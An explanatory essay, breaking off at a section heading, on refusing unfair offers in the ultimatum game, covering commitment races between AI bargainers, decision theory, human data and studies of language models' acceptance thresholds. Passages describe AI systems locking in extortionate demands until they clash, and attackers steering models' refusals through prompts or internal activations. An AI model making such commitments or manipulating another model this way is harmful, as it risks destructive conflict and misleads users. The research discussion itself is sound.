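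## Is refusing unfair offers a good policy, and how often should one refuse?

A person could adopt refusing unfair offers as a deliberate policy, and a developer could build that policy into a bargaining program. Each refusal leaves both sides with nothing, so the policy benefits the responder only if proposers make better offers because they expect refusals. Much of the writing on this trade-off comes from people who worry about how advanced AI systems would bargain with each other, and who start from the commitment race.

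### Why agents who weigh only consequences race to commit

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Suppose such an agent learns that the other side has committed to taking 8 of 10 euros or leaving both with nothing. The agent accepts 2 euros because that is more than nothing, even though the other side made the commitment only because it expected this response. When the same agent makes the offer, it commits to demanding 8 euros whenever it expects the other side to give in.

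When two such agents are about to meet, each wants the other to learn of its commitment before choosing a demand. The advantage depends on how much each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that first works out the other's commitment can only adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other. Both would do better if both took longer to learn about each other, but whichever waits longer risks getting the small share, so both commit when they know least. If each binds itself to demanding 8 without knowing of the other's commitment, both get nothing.

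Among people, reputation limits this behavior, since someone who gives in to a bully can expect more bullying. Kokotajlo suggests reputation might limit AI systems less. A program could bind itself by changing its own code, and the stakes of a single bargain could outweigh any later loss of reputation. Kokotajlo presents disaster as a risk worth preventing, not as the likely outcome.

The main reply is that committing early to a greedy demand helps only if the other side gives in, so it brings no advantage if responders refuse often enough. Kokotajlo agrees that agents who refuse such demands could avoid the race to commit first, but isn't confident that developers will build them, partly because giving in is correct under standard theories of rational choice.

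In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) traces the disagreement to the difference between causal and logical decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. Refusing an offer of 1 dollar can't improve that offer, so the responder should accept. Under logical decision theory, the responder also considers that the proposer may have predicted the responder's answer. A policy that includes refusing 1 dollar can then be better than one that doesn't, because the policy affects what the proposer offers.

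This reasoning works only if the proposer can at least roughly predict what the responder will do. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) objects that if a stranger who knows nothing about you offers 2 dollars, refusing just costs you 2 dollars. The value of the policy, like the evolutionary payoff of refusing, depends on what proposers can observe about the responder.

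### Refusing just often enough

A responder doesn't have to refuse every low offer to make low offers unprofitable. In a novel, Yudkowsky describes a rule that children learn for dividing a sum, and the essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for 10 dollars. The responder accepts any offer of 5 or more. For an offer x below 5, the responder accepts at random, with a probability slightly below

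5 / (10 − x)

The proposer keeps 10 − x when the responder accepts, so on average the proposer earns slightly less than (10 − x) × 5 / (10 − x) = 5. The table gives the limiting probabilities and their consequences.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Responder's average earnings | Average amount destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 5/8 (63%) | 1.25 | 3.75 |
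| 1 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A responder who refuses every offer below 5 gets nothing from those offers. Under the randomized rule, the responder sometimes gets money from a proposer who makes a low offer by mistake or out of stubbornness, and a proposer who wants the most money on average still has no reason to make one.

At exactly these probabilities, the proposer would earn the same on average from every offer up to 5, so the responder has to accept low offers slightly less often to discourage them. Yudkowsky's 2016 version does this by raising 5 / (10 − x) to the power 1.01. The proposer then expects about 4.99 dollars from offering 4 and 4.97 from offering 1. An expected loss of 3 cents would deter someone who cares only about average earnings, but probably not someone who enjoys a gamble and would rather have a 55% chance of 9 dollars than a certain 5. Against real people, a responder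 would need to accept low offers even less often.

It is also hard to prove that one is following such a rule. The essay's author tried a version of it at work, telling a manager that the chance of staying at the company would be 100% after the top performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager never saw the roll. Someone who announces such odds could ignore the die and always stay, just as a responder could announce the rule and accept every offer. A proposer would need to see many responses to tell the difference.

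### Human responders and the rule

In ordinary laboratory games, people accept an offer of 2 out of 10 roughly half the time. A proposer who offers 2 therefore earns about 4 on average, compared with 5 from an equal split that is always accepted. An acceptance rate of 62% would be low enough to make offering 2 less profitable than the equal split, so people refuse offers this low more often than the rule requires.

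For higher offers, the answer depends on which data one uses. The table shows a proposer's average earnings from each offer under two sets of acceptance rates that Yudkowsky reports and under the curve that Akdeniz and van Veelen fitted to pooled experiments. The second column covers people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone stops to correct a tempting wrong answer. Yudkowsky read those rates off a graph.

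| Offer | Average responders | High scorers on the test | Pooled experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 5.52 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 3.57 | 5.38 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 2.64 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.34 | 3.85 |

The average responders in the first column accept an offer of 3 only 45% of the time, whereas under the rule they would accept it 71% of the time, so they give up more money than they need to. In the pooled experiments, many of which had high stakes, responders accept offers of 3 and 4 too often, so a proposer earns more from either than from an equal split.

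The high scorers accept more at every level, which makes an offer of 4 more profitable for the proposer than an offer of 5. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) also links reflection to acceptance. In its first study, 54.3% of 184 participants accepted an unfair offer. Accepting a single anonymous unfair offer is sensible, but when a whole population reasons this way, proposers make more unfair offers.

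Other groups reject low offers much more often. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, so a proposer who offered them 3 out of 10 would expect to keep little more than 3.50 on average. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020), which used data from 2,000 classroom experiments, found that people accept even slightly unequal splits less often, and more slowly, than equal ones.

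Yudkowsky suggests that harshness could make sense if some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose most people accept an offer of 3 with a 70% chance, which earns the proposer 4.90 on average, and doves accept it with a 90% chance, which earns 6.30. If more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, the proposer averages more than 5 by offering 3, so the others would have to refuse more often to make up for the doves. But the acceptance rates in the table already include any doves who took part, and those in the first column are still well below what the rule requires. The explanation works only if people formed their habits where doves were more common than in these experiments.

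These averages also don't show that anyone refuses at random. A proposer who meets a stranger faces the same odds of refusal whether each responder decides at random or different responders have different fixed minimums they will accept. The difference matters once the proposer knows the responder, because a proposer who knows that someone's minimum is 2 will offer only 2.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

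Any policy of refusing unfair offers needs a standard of fairness, and the other side may have a different one. If the responder thinks 5/5 is fair and the proposer sincerely thinks 6/4 is, they lose the deal one time in six under the randomized rule. If the proposer thinks 8/2 is fair, they lose it three times in eight. Under flat refusal, even a tiny disagreement prevents a deal. Yudkowsky points out that a responder who insists on 5 dollars and a proposer who thinks 4.99 is fair would both get nothing, whereas under the randomized rule the responder would accept 4.99 almost every time.

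An even split is an obvious standard for dividing 10 euros that nobody has earned, but many bargains have no obvious standard. Suppose two firms have to share 10 hours on a machine, and the first can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each firm 5 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first firm gets 3 hours and 20 minutes and the second gets 6 hours and 40 minutes. If each firm commits to the formula that favors it, their demands add up to 11 hours and 40 minutes. In Kokotajlo's example of a disastrous commitment race, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but one defines it by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they end up at war.

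An earlier paper, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), proposes a compromise that doesn't reward anyone for adopting a self-serving standard. Two players will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives them 12 points each and constant defection gives them 8 each. The first player considers 12/12 fair, while the second considers 11/13 fair, with the 13 going to the second player. If the first player accepted 11/13, the second would gain a point by claiming a different standard. But the first player can safely accept 10/11, because the second then gets 11 instead of the 12 from an equal split, and both still do better than 8. Under this rule, a player accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than the player considers fair. *Cooperative Oracles* develops the idea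 formally, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

Both of Yudkowsky's proposals waste some of the possible gains from bargaining, and some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong that any bargaining solution must waste some gains or give someone a reason to lie about their preferences.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2023) illustrates another weakness of the step-down procedure with two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that a disagreement can no longer lead to a damaging fight, and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

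More recent work looks for ways to make clashes less harmful without settling what is fair. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could agree beforehand that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the conflict and honor the result instead of fighting. Another version guarantees each side at least what it would have got by conceding completely, 40% here. But if a clash does less damage, a greedy demand is also less risky. The plan therefore works only if each side can trust the other not to demand more because of it, and the agenda treats the conditions for this as an open research question.

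### A rock with $9 painted on it

Refusal can deter only someone who could have chosen differently. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, where LDT stands for logical decision theory, describes a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The other player does best by naming $1, even though this leaves $9 for the rock.

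From this the essay concludes that no policy is best against every opponent. If a policy X always names 1 against the rock, then the rock gets 9 dollars when it plays X, while X averages at most 5 against a copy of itself. If X sometimes names more than 1 against the rock, it averages less than 1 dollar, and a rock with "$1" painted on it would do better.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to refuse people. Commenters on the essay reply that a rock gains nothing from its 9 dollars, and that if someone painted the number and will collect the money, the game is against that person. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody should turn down a harvest because a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But if somebody designed a robot that rejects every offer below 9 dollars, he says people should offer it 9 at most 55% of the time, so that designers have no reason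 to build more such robots. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that refusing an agent that has made itself a rock punishes its earlier decision to do so.

A responder often can't tell which kind of rock it is facing. Suppose that some of the proposers who would make a final offer of 1 out of 10 are natural rocks, and the rest are strategic and will offer 5 if they expect refusals. A responder who accepts everything gets 1 from all of them. A responder who follows the randomized rule averages 0.56 from a natural rock and gets 5 from a strategic proposer, which is better overall if more than 1 in 10 are strategic. Always refusing offers of 1 is better than accepting everything if more than 1 in 5 are strategic. So refusing can be the better policy even when most of these proposers are natural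 rocks, as long as the strategic ones know about the policy.

The essay on superintelligence began as an argument that commitment races are easy to avoid, but it came to identify a possibly fatal flaw in that argument. A responder might yield only to rocks (agents that commit to a demand and never change it) that committed without knowing the responder would yield. If many responders make this exception, committing blindly to a greedy demand becomes advantageous and the race could start again, even though the exception seems harmless because nobody could have been responding to it. Whether refusal can deter an agent that never considered the responder's policy is still in dispute.

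People already make roughly the distinction the reply depends on. They punish a bad outcome far less when it came from a roll of the dice than when someone chose it deliberately, and they refuse an 8/2 offer less often when the proposer had no better option. Yudkowsky takes the second finding as a sign that people behave as if they were reasoning about one another's policies. But people would show the same pattern if they were only reacting to how much the proposer was to blame.

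### What if the proposer commits first?

DiGiovanni mainly objects that a refusal policy assumes the proposer will adjust to it. To avoid exploitation, the responder has fixed a policy without regard to what the proposer demands. The proposer can do the same, reasoning that many responders will give in to a demand that nothing can change. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a responder announcing the randomized rule and the proposer answering that the offer is a fifth, locked in before the proposer heard who the responder would be.

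Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that the rules of the ultimatum game make it easier for the proposer to commit than for the responder. The responder can state a policy of refusing unfair offers, but is not committed to it until they refuse one.

But a proposer who commits to an offer without knowing the responder still has to guess how responders behave. If most responders refuse offers of a fifth often enough, committing to that offer loses money on average, even if the proposer commits first. Refusal can therefore deter even these blind commitments, provided it is common and proposers know that it is. However, each refusal mainly benefits other responders. Someone who accepts 2 euros from a proposer who has already committed gets the money and still benefits from the better offers that other people's refusals produce. A calculating responder would be tempted to accept, which is one reason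 a habit or an emotion might sustain the policy better than calculation.

DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. But this isn't certain. AI systems with different histories may expect to meet different kinds of agents, and one that expects to meet mostly agents that give in has a reason to make extreme demands.

### When the refuser becomes the extortioner

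A responder who can make proposers offer 5 by refusing lower offers might use the same method to get 8. The randomized rule works for any target. For a target of 8, the responder accepts any lower offer x with a probability slightly below 2 / (10 − x). The responder would then accept an equal split less than 40% of the time, and a proposer who cares only about money would do best to offer 8.

*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* argues that even demanding 5 dollars looks like a threat. A proposer plans to offer 1 dollar, and the responder threatens to leave them both with nothing unless the offer rises to 5. Many people who recommend refusing unfair offers also recommend never giving in to threats, and a proposer who followed that advice would ignore the responder's demand.

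One way out is for proposers to use the same rule. If a responder accepts nothing below 9, Yudkowsky's proposer might offer 9 half the time and 1 otherwise. The responder then averages 4.50, less than the 5 from an equal split, and so gains nothing by demanding 9. The proposer averages only 0.50, but would get nothing by never offering 9.

Refusing unfair offers stops extortion only if both sides already have some idea of what is fair. A commenter on the 2026 essay argues that this idea has to come from outside the game, because the payoffs can't settle it. In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob are dividing apples, and Bob says each apple is worth two units to him and only one to her. He could be hungrier, or he could have chosen a different scale. For a sum of money that nobody has earned, half is the natural focal point, and most of Chlaß and Miettinen's committed responders demanded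 that much.

### How far human refusals support the reply

In ordinary laboratory games, a proposer who commits to demanding 8 or 9 out of 10 would usually earn less than one who offers half. To that extent, the reply to Kokotajlo describes how people behave. Responders don't need to understand the argument for their refusals to work, because proposers lose the money whatever the reason for the refusal.

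Human refusal protects much less well against moderate demands. On the pooled curve, a proposer who commits to keeping 7 out of 10 earns 15% more than one who offers half. The protection also weakens as stakes rise. With Slonim and Roth's largest pie, a proposer who offered 3 out of 10 could expect to earn about 6.10. People yield most often when the stakes are highest, which is also when commitment races would matter most.

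These figures come from games whose rules made the offers final. People might respond differently if the proposer had chosen to make a low offer final.

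## Do AI language models refuse unfair offers?

A policy of refusing unfair offers protects a bargainer only if someone carries it out. When people use a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to bargain for them, the model's own tendencies help determine which offers it accepts. Researchers have tested dozens of models in the ultimatum game. Some accept almost any offer, some accept only about half or more, and a few refuse even an equal split.

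The first studies, in 2023 and 2024, mostly tested whether models could stand in for human participants. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) mentions one in which ChatGPT largely played as people do, and others in which models matched human results better when researchers gave them an invented age, gender and personality. Later studies have focused more on how models play without these invented traits.

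### Minimum offers from a few cents to half

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in both roles. They asked each model, as responder, for the lowest share of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 it would accept. The proposer was a person in some prompts and another AI model in others, and the tested model either decided for itself or advised a person. They asked each question 50 or 100 times, always in a new conversation. The table shows the average answers and what the same models offered as proposers.

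| Model | Average minimum acceptable offer | Average offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3, larger | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2, smaller | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% |

GPT-5 mini would accept as little as about 2 cents out of 10 dollars, almost like the payoff-maximizing responder in game theory. The smaller Llama and Mistral models behave more like people, whose minimum acceptable offers averaged between 33% and 40% of the total in large experiments.

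Araujo and Uhlig also describe an altruistic pattern, in which a model gives away well over half of the money. They find it mainly in proposers. A responder's stated minimum can't reveal altruism, because a responder who wants the proposer to do well will accept 1 dollar as readily as one who wants only the dollar. The larger Llama behaved very differently in the two roles. When it played for itself against another AI, it offered more than 90% of the money on average as a proposer but asked for only about 28% as a responder.

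### Different answers for people and machines

For three of the models, the smallest share they would accept fell as the amount being split grew, as it does for people. In fitted trends, DeepSeek's minimum fell from about 24% of $10 to 4% of $10,000, Gemma's from 20% to 3%, and the smaller Llama's from 43% to 29%. The minimum hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Mistral.

The larger Llama's minimum acceptable share rose with the stakes only when it played for itself against another AI, from about 2% of 10 dollars to about half of 10,000 dollars. In every other combination, it would accept less than 8%. The smaller Llama generally required at least half, but accepted far less when it played for itself against an AI. When Gemma advised a person about another person's offer, it recommended rejecting anything below about 35% of 10 dollars but accepting almost any share of 10,000 dollars.

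People tend to refuse fewer low offers from a computer than from a person. The models don't all share this tendency. On average, DeepSeek asked for about 6 percentage points more from a human proposer than from an AI, while the larger Llama asked for about 15 points less from a human.

The comparison between deciding and advising is flawed because the researchers asked a different question in each case. When the model decided for itself, they asked for the lowest share it "would" accept, and when it advised a person, they asked for the lowest share the person "should" accept. Some of the difference between the answers may come from that change in wording.

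### What models expect others to refuse

A model's offers are indirect evidence of which offers it predicts responders will refuse. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models as proposers only, with sums of 20 to 200,000 rupees to split, and compared their offers with what they gave in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. A proposer trying to avoid refusal should give more in the ultimatum game, but only five of the ten models did so consistently. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators, so the risk of refusal can't explain their generosity.

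Four models always offered more than the people in the Indian experiment, two always offered less, and the other four offered more or less depending on the stakes. People in that experiment offered a smaller share as the amount to be split grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that did this steadily, and its offers were far lower than the people's. DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was a single rupee. In its written reasoning, it worked through how little it could offer without being refused.

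A model that predicts everyone will accept any offer can give bad advice. When GPT-5 mini advised people on what to offer another person, it recommended giving away less than 4% of the total on average. If people refuse anything below a quarter, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, someone who followed this advice would lose about 92% of what they could have earned.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, about as much as people do, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The more capable models played each version of a game only once, so each of those models' figures is rough.

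Affonso also found that behavior changes a lot between model generations. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If refusal rates change as much, measurements from the first half of 2026 may not hold for models released since.

### Yes or no to an actual offer

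A model that states a minimum of 30% may still accept an offer of 20%. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested more directly whether models refuse low offers by presenting 12 models with fixed offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. All 12 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and were small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

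The fixed offers solved a problem with an earlier version of the experiment. Each model had played both roles, so a model that always offered half never had to respond to a low offer. Seven of the nine models examined had never received an offer between 30 and 40 points, the range that interested Bin Tareaf most.

In the ordinary game, several models refused low offers and accepted higher ones. The boundary was 25 points for Qwen3-14B, 33 for two older Qwen models and 50 for Mistral. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, the minimum acceptable offer for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was also nearly half, so the two methods gave fairly similar results for this model.

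Other models gave essentially the same response whatever the offer. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B refused essentially every offer, including an equal split, so their high refusal rates are not evidence that they were enforcing fairness. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer.

Bin Tareaf then changed the game so that refusing gave the responder 40 points, which means a responder who wants points should refuse anything lower. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did this reliably, refusing offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepting 40 and above. Qwen3-14B's acceptance threshold rose only from 25 to 33, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B still accepted offers of 10.

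In the ordinary game, Qwen3-32B had no clear boundary between the offers it refused and those it accepted. In the changed game it refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing them would have earned it 7 and 3 more points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorized boundary, because summaries of human experiments often say people refuse offers below about a third. That is plausible, but a model that was bad at comparing payoffs could also have made the same choices.

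The changed game measures attention to payoffs. It can't measure willingness to pay for a refusal, because refusing a low offer there is profitable.

### Does reasoning make models accept more?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the one model trained to do this was the only one whose boundary followed the payoffs. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in choices between gambles, where models that reasoned first were more consistent and came closer to maximizing their expected winnings.

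Reasoning models don't accept every positive offer, though we might expect them to. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, the larger version of DeepSeek-R1 required about 24% of $10 to accept, more than Gemma or the larger Llama did. Reasoning may make a model more responsive to payoffs without leading it to accept any share, however small.

This evidence comes largely from DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs. Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so the experiment doesn't compare the same model with and without it. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step can also change its behavior. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

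### Inducing sadness and disgust

Experiments have found that sad or disgusted people refuse unfair offers more often. Tak and colleagues tested whether this is also true of language models. For totals of 5 to 15 dollars, they used every whole-dollar offer below half, 47 in all, and asked the model to answer each with a single word, accept or reject.

The researchers induced emotions in two ways. One was to describe a feeling in the prompt and ask the model to adopt it. The other was to add a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it processed the offer, without mentioning the emotion in the prompt. Sadness and disgust increased refusals in most of the models, including Qwen3-4B, which they studied most closely. The clearest exception was a version of Olmo 3, whose refusals changed little or decreased.

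When the prompt names the feeling, a model can act out what it has read about sad people. In one example, a model's reasoning favored taking a gamble, but it declined because the user wanted it to show fear. Changing the model's internal activity instead rules out that it is just following an explicit instruction, but it could still have learned to associate words about sadness with words about refusing. Tak and colleagues suspect that the result is so consistent because training text covers the ultimatum game and its emotional effects well.

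These experiments show that an operator, or an attacker who can alter the prompt, could change how often a model refuses. They are not evidence that models refuse out of anger or any other feeling when nobody induces one.

### When bargaining continues after a refusal

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games between copies of six models. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and told some to think first about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide 10 dollars. A refusal in any of the first four rounds cost nothing and brought a new offer, so most refusals in this experiment were haggling.

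Two fair players always reached a deal, and two models instructed to be greedy did so in about 94% of games. Greedy proposers usually compromised somewhat and kept 60% to 64% on average, although the researchers had expected greedy people to keep at least 70%.

The study also reports which methods made the models more human-like, but it doesn't compare them with people playing the same game. Yadav and colleagues set their own human standard based on earlier literature. For example, they expected a greedy responder to reject anything below 60%. When the models thought about both players, the offers they accepted seemed to move closer to this standard, but most effects of the reasoning method disappeared when the researchers accounted for similarities between related games.

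The distinction between costly and profitable refusal also matters in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Ali had Qwen3-Next-80B speak for each of three groups and told it to earn as much as possible for whichever group it was representing. After one group's representative asked for a plan, a second picked one to put to a vote, and a single vote against it meant that every group got a fallback payoff. The model voted against all 83 plans that would have lowered its own group's payoff and for all 37 that helped every group.

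Refusing is useful behavior in a negotiator here, but a purely selfish responder would also have refused, because each refusal earned more than accepting. The proposer's choice of plan caused most of the failed deals. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games.

### What is a refusal worth when there is no money?

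Nobody pays the language model in these tests, and it has nothing to spend money on. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes the model's tokens as though they "have real monetary value", but the model still receives no money. Every refusal is therefore in effect an answer to a hypothetical question, and such answers are weak evidence even when people give them.

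When a model bargains for a user, the user's real money is at stake. The tests are relevant to that user if the model responds to real deals much as it does to imaginary ones. It might, since it answers a written description in both cases. But a real task also comes with instructions, a history and a client. Araujo and Uhlig found large differences between deciding and advising, which suggests that such details can affect a model's answer.

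The models were also trained on published experiments, textbooks and web pages that describe the game and which offers people usually refuse. Araujo and Uhlig doubt that the models were copying, because the reasons the models gave seldom suggested it. But they also warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what produced its answer. Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they recognized the experiments, and found that recognition didn't predict how they behaved. Neither check settles whether the models were copying, because a model can be influenced by text it was trained on without being able to name the source.

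The questions have become standard. *BehaviorBench* (2026) and *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) use exactly the same question about the smallest share of $100 a responder would accept. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) words it slightly differently. Standard wording makes results easier to compare, but repeating the same question can't show whether a model's answer depends on the wording.

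The wording of the prompt probably affects how models respond to unfair offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which models refused low offers unless researchers explicitly told them to act as purely rational maximizers. When Polachek and colleagues added one sentence telling ten models to act like humans, seven made higher offers, even though many of the models had already been offering more than people do. Changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning can also affect behavior. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

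Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this problem. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. Fifty answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than a sample of 50 people, so a very small p-value shows only that the model answers that prompt consistently.

### Tests that would match the human experiments

In human experiments, researchers learned most about motives by holding the offer constant and changing the situation. The tests of language models described here change the stakes, the model's instructions and whether the proposer is a person or an AI. None compares a proposer who chose to make a low offer final with one whose offer is final only because of the rules, and none varies whether the proposer learns of a refusal.

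Both comparisons would be easy to run. A researcher could offer a model 2 dollars out of 10 and, in one version, tell it that the proposer had deliberately given up the power to change the offer. The same model could also play the impunity game. If it refused as often there as in the ordinary game, it would be following a rule to refuse unfair offers regardless of what refusing achieves. A model that refused only when refusing hurt the proposer would behave more like most people.

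Privacy is harder to arrange for a model than for a person. An experimenter can leave a person alone in a cubicle with an envelope, but someone can always read what a model writes, and training may have shaped its responses accordingly. Researchers can only state in the prompt that the proposer will never learn the model's decision.

A model's refusals are less private than a person's, because anyone with access to the same model can ask it beforehand what it would accept. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, the size of the pie and the types of player explained more than half of the variation in the smallest offer a model would accept for four of the six models, and GPT-5 mini's minimum was always close to zero. A proposer who knew they were facing GPT-5 mini could offer it a few cents out of 10 dollars and expect it to accept.

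## Does training preserve or remove the tendency to refuse?

GPT-5 mini accepts offers of a few cents out of 10 dollars, while Mistral's small model requires nearly half, and both tendencies come from training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, they reward the model for answers that people rate highly or for completing tasks. Researchers also build simpler programs that learn to bargain only from their own earnings. Any of these methods could preserve or remove a tendency to refuse.

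### Copying people who refuse

A model trained only to predict text has no single refusal threshold to copy, because human writing includes stories about people who walk out on insulting offers, reports of experiments in which half the responders turn down 2 dollars, and textbooks explaining why a rational player accepts 1 cent. The model continues whichever kind of text the prompt resembles.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) tested how well models of different sizes reproduce human responses. Each prompt described one named person offering another part of 10 dollars, and the model supplied the second person's answer. With the largest model, the second person nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted 1 dollar or nothing. With smaller models, the acceptance rate was about the same whatever the offer. A model may therefore need to be fairly capable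 before it reproduces the human pattern. But the prompts asked for a story about other people, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would answer an offer made to it.

In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), a model played a man called Jerry by completing the sentence "Jerry decides to". When the prompt called for fairness, the model treated a roughly even split as fair, but it also had Jerry accept an offer of all the money. Most human responders also accept generous offers, so the model may have copied people quite well in this case.

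*GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* reports that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, recommended refusing at most 10% of the time, compared with about 40% among people. It recommended refusal more often as offers became more unfair. It almost never rejected the same divisions when they were options to choose from rather than another person's offer, so its advice didn't reflect a dislike of inequality as such.

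GPT-3.5 recommended refusal even less often at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely answer more often. The paper describes the resulting advice as more rational in the game-theoretic sense, but the change could be just an arithmetic effect of the lower temperature. If a model chooses between two words and favors "accept" by 9 to 1, halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, and refusals fall from 10% to about 1%. In a model that refused 60% of the time, the same change would raise refusals to about 69%.

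GPT-3.5's low refusal rate could come from post-training or from the text it learned to predict. To find out, researchers would have to make the same offers to one model before and after post-training, and none of the studies described here did so. The comparison would be difficult because a model without post-training continues text instead of following instructions. Its refusal rate could depend heavily on whether the prompt reads like a novel or an economics exam.

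### Training a model to be helpful

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that when developers reward answers people like during post-training, some models may become too polite and give away well over half the money. They relate this to the "alignment tax", a loss of some abilities when developers train a model to be a helpful assistant. Their conjecture mainly concerns proposers, and they tested no model without post-training.

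Training on human ratings could raise or lower the smallest offer a model accepts. An agreeable model might accept 2 dollars out of 10 to avoid conflict, or it might hold out for 5 and explain that both sides deserve an equal share. If a user asks whether to take the 2 dollars, a rater may prefer "accept" because the user ends up with more money, or "refuse" because the offer is insulting. Training on these ratings would move the model's threshold towards the answer most raters prefer.

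*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* offers a clue about how generosity and refusal might change together. The researchers told a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, then asked it to divide $100 in the dictator game. It gave away an average of 49.1% when "generous" and 22.1% when "selfish". They then combined several hundred features of the model's internal activity that consistently differed between the two prompts into a pattern they could add to or subtract from that activity.

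The researchers had found the pattern in a game where nobody can refuse. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised the minimum offer the model would accept, and subtracting it lowered the minimum. The prompt no longer called the model generous or selfish.

The pattern looks more like a concern for equal division than altruism. Such a concern would lead a dictator to give more and a responder to demand more, whereas altruism towards the proposer would lead a responder to demand less. If training changes models in a similar way, making a model more selfish would also make it easier to exploit, because it would accept lower offers.

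Another possibility is that the pattern simply makes the model name larger sums of money. In every social game the researchers tried, the more generous or fair-minded answer was also the larger number. They tested this possibility with three numerical puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so a general push towards larger numbers may affect these answers less than it affects a free choice. The researchers also altered a trained model's activity directly, so their experiment can't show what further training would do.

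### A reward of 2 against a reward of 0

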